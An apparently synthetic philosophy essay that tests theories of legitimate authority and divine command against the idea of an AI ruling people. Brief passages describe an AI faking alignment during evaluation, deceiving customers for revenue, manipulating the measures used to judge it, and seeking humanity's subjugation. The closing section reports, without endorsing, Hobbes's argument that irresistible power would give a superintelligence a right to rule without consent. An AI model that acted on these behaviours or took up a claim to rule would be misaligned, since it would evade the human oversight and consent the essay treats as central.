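# Theological arguments about legitimate authority and their bearing on rule by AI

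## What legitimate authority means for an AI

Legitimate authority is a right to make decisions that other people have a duty to follow. Political philosophers ask who has such a right and where it comes from. Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have long asked the same questions about God, and about the kings, judges and scholars who claimed to rule in God's name. Progress in artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether people would owe obedience to an AI that made better decisions than any person or parliament.

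AI sovereignty here means that an AI holds final decision-making authority over people. Governments also use the phrase to mean a country's control of its own AI industry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "sovereign" differently. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he sorts advanced AIs into types, which *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. This definition is about how an AI works, not what rights it has, so according to the guide, an AI that held an office job and never took over the world would count as a sovereign. It is safe to infer that an AI could also have final authority without being a sovereign in this sense, as an oracle would if a law obliged everyone to do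 whatever it answered.

### Power, expertise, authority and legitimacy

A robber with a gun has power. The victim hands over a wallet because refusing is dangerous, and would do the robber no wrong by running away instead. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund compares brute power to a knife, which people can use rightly or wrongly, and points out that the moral questions about knives have little to do with what knives are like.

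A doctor has expertise, which Viehoff (2016) defines in *Authority and Expertise* as judging a subject more reliably than other people do, so someone can be an expert for one person and not for another. A diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe it, but does not oblige the patient to have an operation. The surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Authority is the standing to create duties for others by issuing directives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Before the law, drivers had a duty only to drive safely. Afterwards they have a duty to keep to 55, even where 60 would be just as safe. Philosophers call such duties content-independent because they come from the rule's source rather than its merits.

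Legitimacy belongs to a ruler or a decision that has a right to bind those subject to it. Suppose that a jury convicts a thief after a proper trial, while a neighbour who has reached the same conclusion locks the thief in a cellar. Both are right about the theft and both have the means to confine the thief, but only the jury's verdict binds anyone. Estlund argues that, within limits, it binds even when the jury has made a mistake: a jailer who privately believes a convict innocent may not simply open the cell. (He uses "legitimacy" more narrowly, for the moral permission to issue and enforce commands.)

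Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate when its subjects generally accept its authority. Philosophers call this de facto authority and distinguish it from the right to rule. If millions of people habitually did whatever an AI told them, the AI would have something close to legitimacy in Weber's sense, but this would not show that they owed it obedience.

### Raz's service conception

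The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory most favourable to a capable AI's claim to authority, and he returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On his service conception, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. For instance, people have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, and a good tax authority helps them by working out what that share is.

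The theory has three parts. According to the normal justification thesis, a ruler normally has authority over a subject if the subject would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by treating the ruler's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the dependence thesis, the ruler should base directives on those same reasons, not on private purposes. Under the preemption thesis, a directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons rather than being one more reason for her to weigh.

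Suppose an employer must repeatedly decide whether a risk to her staff is serious enough to stop work. She already has a duty not to injure them. She is right 70% of the time when she decides alone and 95% of the time when she follows an AI. Because following the AI helps her fulfil that duty better, the AI meets the normal justification thesis on this matter, and she has a duty to stop work when it directs her to.

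She gets the full benefit of the AI's accuracy only if she sets her own judgment aside and obeys it, instead of treating its answers as advice. Suppose, for simplicity, that each decision is a yes or a no and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The two will disagree in 320 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI will be right in 285 of those. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, her accuracy drops from 95% to 82.5%. Raz allows exceptions for clear cases, so she need not obey the AI when it is obviously wrong.

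This authority varies by person and by question. A safety engineer who is right 97% of the time need not defer to the AI on the same question, and the employer need not defer to it on questions where it does no better than she does. Raz also holds that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose. He should still choose his own friends, and presumably the same would be true if an AI could pick good friends for him 95% of the time.

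Present systems are just as uneven in ability. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), based on a proof an Anthropic model produced, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. Yet the research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

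A harder problem for the theory is how the employer would know that the figure is 95%. Viehoff argues that expertise can justify a duty to obey only if the subject can identify the expert reliably enough; otherwise obedience reintroduces the unreliability it was meant to remove. Suppose two systems are both advertised as 95% accurate, but one of them is right only 40% of the time. If she picks between them by tossing a coin, her expected accuracy is 67.5%, which is worse than she manages alone. She has to pick the good one more than about 55% of the time for obeying to improve on her own judgment.

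Checking an AI's track record may become nearly impossible if the AI is a superintelligence, one that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests theories of government against such a system and judges Raz's the most promising route to legitimacy, because it requires people to assess a track record but not to follow the reasoning. Legislators assess central banks this way, using inflation figures. But a superintelligence could change the world so much that no one could say how things would have gone without it, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. Rost thinks it might be the only party able to tell whether those measures reflect what people care about. The employer can count injuries, but she would find it much harder to check how well an AI ran an economy.

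Other critics think the theory makes authority too easy to acquire. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. A client who ignores the adviser may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand compliance. Raz replies that a duty to do as an authority directs need not be a duty owed *to* the authority. His reply would mean that the employer does wrong by keeping the site open, but does not wrong the AI.

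Thomas Christiano gives an example that poses a problem for the normal justification thesis. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will run it badly and slow production. He complies better with his own reasons by taking their orders than by refusing, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Scott Hershovitz raises a related objection about procedure, that the thesis allows a rational and expert dictator to be legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as one of the more potent criticisms. To repair the thesis, Nathan Adams proposes requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. That requirement seems right, but accepting it means accepting that better results alone do not make an authority legitimate.

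### Estlund's objection

Estlund argues that expertise does not by itself confer authority. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he opposes: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if so, those who know should rule; therefore the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. He rejects the third step instead, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this step the expert/boss fallacy.

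Estlund's favourite illustration is religious. In a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he asks what would follow if whoever knew best had a right to make and enforce the laws. People could then determine whether Catholics had a right to rule just by settling whether Catholicism was true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to settle it. Estlund says the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics, and it is hard to see how substituting an AI would improve it.

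An argument from knowledge to authority needs a principle that connects the two. Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise can support political rule only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable points of view, including many mistaken ones. Objections from crazy or vicious points of view do not count. So even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that would not entitle a government to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund still thinks knowledge matters in politics, since otherwise a coin toss would be as good as an election. He defends democracy because, of the procedures that reasonable people can accept, it is the most likely to reach good decisions.

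The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in that debate, answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Viehoff also reports doubts about whether anyone can draw a principled line between the views that count and those that do not. These are serious objections to Estlund's positive theory, but they don't refute his negative point, because a critic who rejects the acceptability test still has to explain why being right would give someone the authority to rule.

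Raz holds that authority is legitimate when the subject does better by obeying. His theory and Estlund's differ on whether this benefit is enough, but under either theory, an AI that could show only a long list of correct answers would not have legitimate authority. Estlund insists in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question is not rhetorical and that there can be legitimate bosses.

Viehoff distinguishes two roles that expertise might have. It might give people a duty to obey the expert, or it might only be a good reason to appoint the expert to an office whose authority comes from somewhere else. If a parliament put an AI in charge of setting interest rates, banks would have to comply because of the statute, just as they would if a less capable official held the post. Parliament could also remove the AI from the post.

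### Perfect rulers and actual machines

Disputes about rule by experts tend to get stuck on whether the experts are good enough. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued, in a critique that Rost discusses, that no human group could have the knowledge and virtue such rule would demand. That leaves open how people should respond to a ruler who did have them. Classical theism describes such a ruler, a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and dependent on nothing else. Believers and their critics can therefore take the ruler's competence as given and argue about whether God's commands themselves create moral duties, as divine command theorists hold, or whether even a kind master dominates subjects who cannot contest his decisions.

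If even perfect knowledge and goodness do not give a ruler the right to obedience, then an AI's superior knowledge and decent conduct do not either. The opposite conclusion would imply very little about AI until someone showed that an AI's knowledge and goodness were perfect, and 95% would not be enough.

Some people in the technology industry have already made the comparison seriously. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some hope that AI will overcome death and others fear the end of civilization. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan finds that some people who worry about AI risk hope a well-aligned, nearly omniscient system would supply the best answer to every problem. He also notes that late medieval theologians distinguished what God actually does from the far wider range of things God could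 do, and he likens this to the modern contrast between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He warns that inherited religious expectations may distort how people frame their fears about AI, though he does not think the resemblance discredits those fears.

At least three differences between God and an AI could break the comparison:

- Believers hold that God is good by nature. Developers have to train good aims into an AI, and they may fail. Rost cites research on how a model might appear aligned during evaluation and pursue other goals once in use.
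- God, on the traditional view, created the people who owe obedience. With AI the relation runs the other way. If making something gives the maker a right to rule it, the argument favours human authority over the machine.
- God has no owner. Companies own the leading AIs and can retrain them, so a person who obeys one may in effect be obeying the company behind it.

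## Divine commands and the Euthyphro dilemma

If divine command theorists are right that acts are morally required because God commands them, at least one being can create moral duties simply by telling people what to do. Plato raised the best-known objection to this kind of view about 2,400 years ago in a conversation about the Greek gods.

### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for killing a servant. Euthyphro's family thinks the prosecution is impious, but Euthyphro is sure that he understands the gods better than his family does, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro answers that piety is what the gods love. When Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, Euthyphro changes his answer to what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or whether the act is pious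 because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. But if the gods love the act because it is pious, their love cannot explain what piety is.

Later philosophers applied the question to belief in one God and broadened it from piety to moral duty in general. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, the dilemma is whether God commands an act because it is morally right or the act is right because God commands it.

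Both answers, or horns, raise a problem. If acts are right because God commands them, then a command to hurt people for fun would make hurting them a duty, and God seems to have had no moral reason to forbid it. If God commands acts because they are already right, they would be right without the command. As the philosopher John Arthur puts it, "God discovers morality rather than inventing it", and so answers to a standard he did not set. The second horn makes God a perfect expert on morality but leaves open whether he has any authority.

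### What divine command theorists claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) gives a general formula for such theories, which is that some moral status depends in some way on some act of God's will. Versions differ in which status, which kind of dependence and which act of will they specify, and the objections are much stronger against some versions than others.

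Philip Quinn at first held that every moral status depends on God's will. Robert Adams and William Alston limit the claim to obligation, meaning whether an act is required, permitted or wrong, and Quinn later adopted their view. On the limited theory, kindness would be good and courage a virtue even if God had commanded nothing. Adams singles out obligation because he thinks it is social. In his view, a person has an obligation when someone demands an act of her and can hold her accountable for not doing it, whereas generosity can be admirable without anyone demanding it.

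Theorists also disagree about whether God must issue a command to create an obligation or need only want people to act in a certain way. Adams insists on a command. He compares the alternative to an unpleasant game in which one player becomes guilty by failing to guess what the other secretly wishes. His opponents reply that "she never told me to help" is a poor excuse for a husband who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher alone.

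Theorists have described the dependence itself in four ways:

- Analysis: "obligatory" means "commanded by God".
- Reduction: the two expressions differ in meaning but pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" pick out the same substance.
- Causation: God's command produces an obligation, which is a separate thing from the command.
- Supervenience: obligations cannot differ unless God's commands differ too.

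Adams began in 1973 by analysing how Jews and Christians use moral words. One awkward result was that a believer who called an act wrong and an atheist who denied it would not be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "wrong". By 1979 he had moved to a reductive account of wrongness, in which believers and atheists share the concept of wrongness as an objective property of acts that gives people a reason to oppose them. Adams argues that if traditional beliefs about God are true, the property that best fits this concept is being contrary to the commands of a loving God.

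All four are accounts of what obligation is. A simpler theory is just that people have one basic duty, to obey God, and that their other duties follow from it. Even an atheist could accept this, because people could have that duty even if there were no God to obey. The Stanford article gives the analogy that privates ought to obey lieutenants even if the army has no lieutenants at the moment.

### Whether cruelty could become a duty

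William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, accepted the first horn more openly than most. He wrote that the acts people call theft and adultery would be duties if God commanded them. "Theft" already implies that the taker has no right to the goods, so after such a command the same act would no longer be theft. Quinn reasons similarly that when God tells the Israelites in Exodus to plunder the Egyptians, the command changes what is due to whom. Adams points out that Ockham was describing what God could do without contradiction and did not expect God to do it.

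That may reassure a believer about the future, but it does not explain what is wrong with cruelty. In *What if God commanded something terrible?* (2009), the philosopher Wes Morriston imagines God ordering the yearly sacrifice of randomly chosen ten-year-olds in a long and painful ritual. On the simplest divine command theory, the sacrifice would then be a duty, and pointing out that God has never given the order does not answer the objection. Adams called the possibility of a divine command to practise cruelty for its own sake "the gravest objection" to the theory.

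Adams answered that an act is wrong if and only if a *loving* God forbids it. A God who demanded cruelty for its own sake would not be loving, so on this account the demand would create no duty.

Limiting the theory to obligation also allows God to have reasons for his commands. In William Wainwright's example, telling the truth is good before God commands it. Its goodness is God's reason for commanding it, and the command makes it a duty. God may still choose some things freely, such as which day people should keep holy. That much arbitrariness seems harmless, since many ordinary duties also depend on accidents, including who one's parents are and where one lives.

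If God merely happens to be loving, he might have been otherwise, and the problem remains. Defenders reply that God is necessarily good, so there is no possible situation in which he commands cruelty for its own sake. Some critics still object that the theory implies "if God commanded torture, torture would be a duty", which they think is false even if God could never command torture. Adams's formula weakens this objection but doesn't fully remove it, since a critic can ask about a loving God who commands torture. But the dispute is then about how to assess conditionals with impossible antecedents, and a believer who trusts in God's goodness has little practical reason to worry about it.

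### What it means to call God good

The theory also threatens to make praise of God empty. If being good consisted in obeying God's commands, "God is good" would mean only that God does what he tells himself to do, which could also be said of a tyrant who kept to his own plans.

The limited theory avoids this because it does not explain love, justice or loyalty in terms of commands, so believers can praise God for those. Alston adds that God has no obligations. He argues that someone ought to do a thing only if she could fail to do it, and that a God who is good by nature could not fail to do what is good. God's goodness therefore cannot consist in doing his duty.

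If love and justice are good because of a principle that holds independently of God, the second horn returns. Alston says instead that God himself is the standard of goodness. He compares God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, which did not have to match any further measure to be a metre long. Explanations have to stop somewhere, and Alston thinks stopping at a particular being is no more arbitrary than stopping at a general principle. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a longer bar would have served just as well, and few people would say the same of a crueller God. Alston's answer therefore depends on the claim that God's character could not have been different.

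The atheist philosopher Kai Nielsen asks how believers know that God is good. They may cite the Bible, the life of Jesus or the state of the world, but they need some prior idea of goodness to see that any of these supports their belief. If they say instead that God is good by definition, as bachelors are unmarried, they still need that idea to decide whether a particular being deserves the name "God". Nielsen concludes that morality does not depend on God.

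This conclusion seems to go further than the argument. People could recognise water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and they might likewise recognise goodness without knowing that it comes from God. Nielsen does show that nobody can establish a being's goodness from that being's word alone.

### Cudworth's prior duty

Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher, raised another objection to the theory in *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published posthumously in 1731. He argued that no ruler can create his own authority by making a law that his subjects must obey him. The law adds nothing if they already have a duty to obey him, and they are free to ignore it if they don't. The same applies to God, so at least one duty must exist before any command does.

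One response is to agree with Cudworth and accept a basic duty to obey God that no command created. A divine command theorist might try to explain that duty using John Rawls's view that people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a just institution ought to do their part in it. By analogy, someone who joins a just religion and benefits from it ought to obey its God. But this bases the duty to obey on a prior duty of fairness, which is Cudworth's point, and it does not cover anyone who never joined.

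Quinn's causal theory needs no prior duty, because it holds that God's commands cause obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory does not explain why the commands always cause obligations. The theory also misdescribes authority. People who obey an authority give "she told me to" as their reason for acting, but on the causal theory God's command only produces an obligation, and the obligation alone is the reason.

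Adams's reduction does better. If being obligatory simply *is* being commanded by a loving God, no prior duty is needed to make the commands binding, and asking for one is like asking what turns H2O into water. More generally, a theorist can explain a duty by citing a fact that is not itself a duty and a necessary connection between the two. Mark Schroeder defended the theory against Cudworth along similar lines in 2005.

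This answers Cudworth's logic, but Adams still has to show that the identity is true. He relies on the idea that an obligation involves someone with the standing to hold people to account, and it is not obvious why that should be only God. Other human beings seem to have such standing too. God's far greater power and knowledge cannot settle the matter, because standing is a question of who is entitled to call others to account, and power and knowledge show only who would be effective at it. (Thomas Hobbes did base God's right to rule on irresistible power, while Mark Murphy denies that even a perfect being has authority automatically.)

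### Ash'arites and Mu'tazilites

Muslim theologians argued over the same questions centuries before Cudworth. The Mu'tazilites, a school that began in Basra in the eighth century, held that human reason can know good and evil without revelation. As evidence, they pointed out that people who reject every prophet still condemn injustice. They also held that God is just and forbids injustice because it is evil.

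Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who died around 935, broke with the Mu'tazilite school at about the age of forty. He and his followers, the Ash'arites, held that good is what God commands and evil is what God forbids. In their view, lying is evil because God has declared it evil, and it would have been good if he had declared it good. They also held that nothing God does can be unjust, because nobody gives him commands. Adams would call God just in a sense that people can recognise, whereas the Ash'arites were readier to say that the rules binding human beings do not apply to God.

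They put the moral agreement between believers and unbelievers down to custom, upbringing and self-interest. They also argued that lying cannot be evil by its very nature, because a man who lies to a killer to save a prophet's life does nothing wrong. The Mu'tazilites of Basra had a more careful theory, in which an act is evil because of the way it occurs. Causing pain is unjust when the victim has not deserved it and no benefit makes up for it, so a surgeon who causes pain may do no wrong.

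The Mu'tazilites had their own version of the prior-duty problem. In it, a prophet asks a man to examine his miracles. The man replies that he has no duty to look until revelation gives him one, and that he will not know whether it has until he looks. The Mu'tazilites argued that the prophet has no answer if all duties come from revelation, so reason must supply at least the duty to investigate.

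Al-Ghazali, an Ash'arite who died in 1111, compared the man to someone who is warned of a lion behind him and refuses to turn round until he knows the warning is true. His refusal is foolish and does not remove the lion. Al-Ghazali also argued that the Mu'tazilites faced the same problem, since the man could equally refuse to reason until he knew that reason obliged him to.

The lion gives the man an excellent motive to look, but this does not show that he would wrong anyone by standing still. Nielsen similarly says that obeying powerful beings in general may be prudent without being a duty. Al-Ghazali would not have accepted this contrast between prudence and duty, because he defined an obligatory act by the harm that follows from leaving it undone. That definition makes it hard to explain why a robber's threats do not also create duties.

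### Putting an AI in God's place

*At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*, a May 2026 New York Times article by Cade Metz, describes the reaction in San Francisco to the Pope's encyclical on AI. Metz interviewed Jeremy Nixon, a founder of AGI House, a group house for AI developers. Nixon expected AI to do what many religions say their gods can do, such as curing diseases, and called it "something analogous to the Second Coming".

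In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick attributes to the founder of AGI House the view that AI "displaces God". He replies by adapting Plato's question to AI, asking whether things would be good because AI chose them or whether AI would choose them because they were good.

Kaebnick thinks the Euthyphro dilemma does not arise with AI. It troubles believers because they cannot imagine God choosing evil, and many of them think God and goodness are inseparable. But an AI's choice would not make something good, and it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something terrible, such as the subjugation of humanity. He concludes that people should pursue the good, and regulate AI accordingly, whether or not AI is a god.

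Kaebnick is right that the dilemma does not trap anyone here, since a person can deny that AI is the source of morality without giving up anything she believes about AI. But the question is still worth asking, because people can take either horn. Kaebnick describes an enthusiast who takes the first, with the attitude "Whatever it's gonna be, it's gonna be great." A philosopher might reach the same horn more carefully, through Roderick Firth's account of moral judgments in terms of how a fully informed and impartial ideal observer would react. Someone could propose a superintelligence for that role. But anyone who checks whether the machine really is informed and impartial is using conditions that the machine did not set.

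The second horn attracts people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find out what is good and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral values are objective, an AI might discover and adopt them even if its designers had failed to specify them properly. It concedes that nobody has settled which values these are or how anyone discovers them. Forethought, a research group, adds that people also have little to fear if there are no objective values, because philosophically reflective AIs would then produce an improved version of human values.

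Both arguments work only if the AI cares about what it concludes on reflection. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains why it might not. A system whose only final goal is to increase a company's revenue might work out that deceiving customers is wrong. But giving up its goal would usually reduce revenue, which is all it ultimately cares about, so it has reason to keep the goal and could go on deceiving people however well it understood ethics.

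Defenders of divine command theory can answer this kind of worry about God by appealing to his necessary goodness. That answer is not available for an AI, though this is an inference, since Adams and Alston were not writing about machines. With different training data or rewards, the same developers would have produced an AI with a different character, so a cruel command is an ordinary possibility that developers have to test for. In a passage of Metz's story quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), Nixon said that people still control AI, for purposes such as making money.

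Suppose that a company's model refuses to help landlords deceive their tenants, and that the next year's model, after different training, agrees to help. If the model's choices were the standard of goodness, the deception would have been wrong until the new model's release and right afterwards, and nobody could rightly call the change a mistake. An engineer who retrains the model to correct the mistake is judging it by some other standard. Alston compares God to a measuring bar that sets the standard of length, but the model, unlike God, has an owner who can change it.

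If developers call a system "aligned" only when its values are good, then an aligned AI has good values by definition, but they still have to find out whether their system is aligned. Nielsen makes the same point about the word "God". It has more force for AI, because the system's assurance that it is good would itself be a product of the training in question.

A trained system's values therefore need a standard outside the system. One objection is that human standards may be mistaken and a wiser machine might correct them. *Against Coercion* makes the stronger claim that, if moral truth is objective and the AI is a genuine agent, it would depart from its designers' list of values only where the list was wrong.

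An AI's moral discovery and an error in its training can look the same from outside. Suppose an AI condemns eating meat, which its designers had considered permissible. It may have noticed something they missed or absorbed a quirk of its training data, and it may be equally confident either way. Its designers would have to examine its argument as they would a human critic's, and they might change their own standard as a result. If they cannot follow the argument, they can rely only on the system's track record, which is hard to assess on moral questions. If the argument persuades them, they have a reason to stop eating meat that does not depend on the AI having told them to.

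## Whether power or creation gives a right to rule

Divine command theorists have to explain what gives God the right to command people. Two obvious answers are that God is stronger than everyone else and that God made them. Writers in seventeenth-century Europe argued over both. Because kings claimed to rule in God's name, these writers were also arguing about whether subjects could ever resist a king.

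### Hobbes on irresistible power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes derives the authority of human governments from an agreement among their subjects. God made no agreement with most of humanity, so in chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes bases God's right to rule on "irresistible power". He denies that this right comes from having created people, as if they owed God obedience out of gratitude.

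The argument has five steps:

1. Without government, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. Nobody can enforce this right, because nobody is strong enough to hold down all the others.
3. For the sake of safety, people therefore give the right up and appoint a sovereign by common consent.
4. Someone whom nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and protected everyone as he saw fit.
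5. God is such a being, so he still has the right to rule people and to make them suffer as he pleases.

In Hobbes's account, God rules by a right that everyone starts with and that he has never given up. He needs no one's consent because only the weak have to bargain for their safety. His right extends to hurting the innocent. Hobbes cites the Book of Job, where God answers a blameless man's complaints by pointing to his own power, and adds that animals suffer although they cannot sin.

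Hobbes said that irresistible power would justify the actions of anyone who had it, that lesser power would not, and that only God has irresistible power. Even a strong king lacks it, because he has to sleep and a few weak men can kill him if they work together. His right to rule therefore has to come from his subjects' agreement.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "right". In Hobbes's state of nature, a right is only a freedom to act. Two hungry people can both have a right to the same apple, and neither has a duty to let the other take it. If God merely keeps a right of this kind, he is free to rule, but nobody has a duty to obey him.

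Hobbes argued that the duty to obey God comes from human weakness, because people who know they cannot resist God are bound to yield to him. He asked doubtful readers to imagine two omnipotent beings, and expected them to agree that neither would have to obey the other. The example shows that equals in power owe each other no obedience, but it does not show that the weaker party owes any to the stronger. A robber's victim, for instance, is weaker than the robber but has no duty to obey him.

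Hobbes held that a ruler must govern by words, through laws that the subjects have had a chance to learn and through promises and threats. God has power over stones and plants, but Hobbes thought it only a metaphor to say that God reigns over them. In his view, God's subjects are the people who believe that God governs the world and has given it laws, and atheists are God's enemies.

### Bramhall's reply

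John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, came to this argument through a dispute with Hobbes about free will. According to the editor's notes in Bramhall's collected writings, *The works of the Most Reverend Father in God*, he wrote his main reply in 1646 and it was first printed in 1655. Hobbes held that every human action is the necessary result of earlier causes that go back to God. Bramhall objected that God would then be punishing people for what he had made them do, like a tyrant who makes laws that nobody can keep and then punishes people for breaking them. Hobbes answered that God's power is enough to justify whatever he does.

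Bramhall thought this reversed the relation between power and justice, since people judge uses of power by the standard of justice. He also pointed out that a perfect being cannot do some things, such as lie, and that being unable to lie is not a weakness. He added that God can bind himself, and that having made a covenant with humanity, God punishes people only for breaking it.

Hobbes replied that someone who can release himself from an obligation whenever he likes is not really under one. That is a good argument against trusting a ruler who is restrained only by his own promises. It is weaker against Bramhall's view that God's justice is part of his unchanging nature, so God could not decide to give it up.

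Bramhall also complained that Hobbes gave kings the same privilege as God, since he limited them only by their strength. Hobbes denied this, saying he had claimed only that absolutely irresistible power puts its holder above all law, not that people act justly whenever they are strong enough to escape punishment.

### Leibniz on justice and tyranny

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked Hobbes's position in his essay *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (about 1703). He argued that if whatever God wills is just only because he wills it, God's justice is that of a tyrant, whose motto is "let my will stand for a reason".

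*Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept* (Blank, 2006) sets out two of the essay's arguments. In the first, a powerful judge and a powerless judge give the same verdict on the same act. If justice is whatever pleases the powerful, the powerful judge's verdict is just and the other's is not, although the judges agree about everything. Leibniz thought that anyone who used the word "just" in this way had stopped speaking the same language as other people.

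The second argument is that "just" must mean the same for God as for human beings. Leibniz compares justice to arithmetic, where God thinks the same about numbers as people do. For both, the differences between the consecutive squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9. If God's justice were unrelated to human justice, people who called him just would not know what they were saying.

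Leibniz also argued that if power justified ruling the less powerful, then tyrants and the devil would be rightful rulers. Hobbes could reply that neither a tyrant nor the devil has irresistible power. But if the devil did have it, Hobbes would have to say that the devil ruled by right and could not treat anyone unjustly. Most people would see that as a reason to reject the theory.

The second part of the essay, *Sur la notion commune de la justice*, contains a more searching test. Leibniz begins with the ordinary reasons people have for treating each other well. He had read of a man in the East Indies who escaped a wild elephant because someone in a nearby house stopped it by beating a drum. Had the neighbour refused out of sheer inhumanity, the man would have had a right to complain, as the neighbour would have done in his position. People who refuse such help also have reason to fear being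 hated for it, while those who give it can hope for help in return.

Leibniz then imagines an immortal and invincible being who has nothing to fear from people and nothing to hope for from them. He expects Hobbes to say that such a being would owe people nothing and would have an absolute right over them by conquest. Leibniz replies that God is already in this position, since human beings could never make war on him, but is still just because he takes pleasure in perfection. A few very good people share this motive and would act justly even if they were certain they could get away with a crime.

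If God's right to rule doesn't come from power, it must come from something else. *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings* (Jorati, 2019) concludes that for Leibniz it comes from God's perfect goodness. Leibniz wrote in a letter of 1700 that "government naturally belongs to the best". This view avoids making God a tyrant, but it faces Estlund's question of why knowing best would make someone the boss.

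### Filmer on Adam and the kings

Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist, wanted to show that kings have a right to absolute rule that does not come from their subjects. His *Patriarcha* appeared in 1680, long after his death. Filmer argued that every child is born subject to a father. Jorati quotes the "common opinion" he was opposing, that people are born free from all subjection.

Filmer traced the authority of kings to Adam, who had it both as the father of the human race and through God's grant of dominion over the world. As Leibniz summarises the argument, Filmer gave fathers the same right of property over their children as over their slaves. On this view, Noah would be the absolute monarch of all humanity if he were still alive, because everyone descends from him. Kings later took the place of these fathers, by force or by consent, and their power is absolute because the fathers'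 power was absolute.

Leibniz thought the argument deserved some respect, since parents gain great power over a child by producing and educating it. But he denied that they own the child as they would own a foal or something they had built. He wrote that rational souls are free by nature and cannot lose that freedom. Even if slavery were lawful, a master would have only something like a tenant's right to use land without ruining it, so he would have no right to make a slave wicked or unhappy.

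### Locke on makers and equals

John Locke devoted the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) to refuting Filmer. He pointed out that in Genesis God gives dominion over fish, birds and animals to more than one person, with no mention of a right to rule other people. He also argued that even if Adam's authority did pass to an heir, nobody knows who the heir is, so no king can prove his title.

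Locke added that owning the whole world would not have made Adam a king. Someone who owned all the food could make others obey by threatening to let them starve, but Locke thought this would give him no more right to their obedience than a strong man gets by holding a dagger to a weaker man's throat.

Locke argued that parents do not make their children in the sense that would give them a maker's rights. A father does not design his child's body or know how it works, and he may not even have meant to have a child. The mother contributes at least as much as he does. God does design people, and Locke concluded that they may not kill or enslave one another, or sell themselves into slavery, because they are God's workmanship and therefore his property. Parents do have authority over young children, but only because children need care and cannot yet reason for themselves. A man who abandons his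 child loses this authority, and a foster father who raises the child gains it.

Locke's third argument is that people belong to the same species and have the same faculties, so none of them is by nature the ruler of the rest. He argues that unless God appoints a ruler by some clear sign, adults become subject to a government only by consenting to it.

Locke assumes that making something can give its maker a right to rule it, since he thinks God owns people because he made them. This is open to doubt. Suppose a scientist assembled a living woman from raw chemicals, with a full understanding of every part. The scientist would meet the conditions for being a maker that Locke says parents fail to meet, yet few people would say that the scientist owned the woman. Locke might answer that the scientist, unlike God, did not create the chemicals, but it is hard to see why creating them too would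 make the woman property. If it would not, creation alone does not explain God's authority either, and a believer would do better to appeal to God's goodness, as Leibniz did.

### Overwhelming power and AI

None of these writers discussed machines as rulers, so any conclusions about AI are inferences from their arguments. Of the grounds they considered, overwhelming power is the one an AI could most plausibly acquire. Hobbes's fourth step applies to anyone with irresistible power, so by his argument a superintelligence that could defeat every possible combination of people and machines would have a right to rule without anyone's consent.

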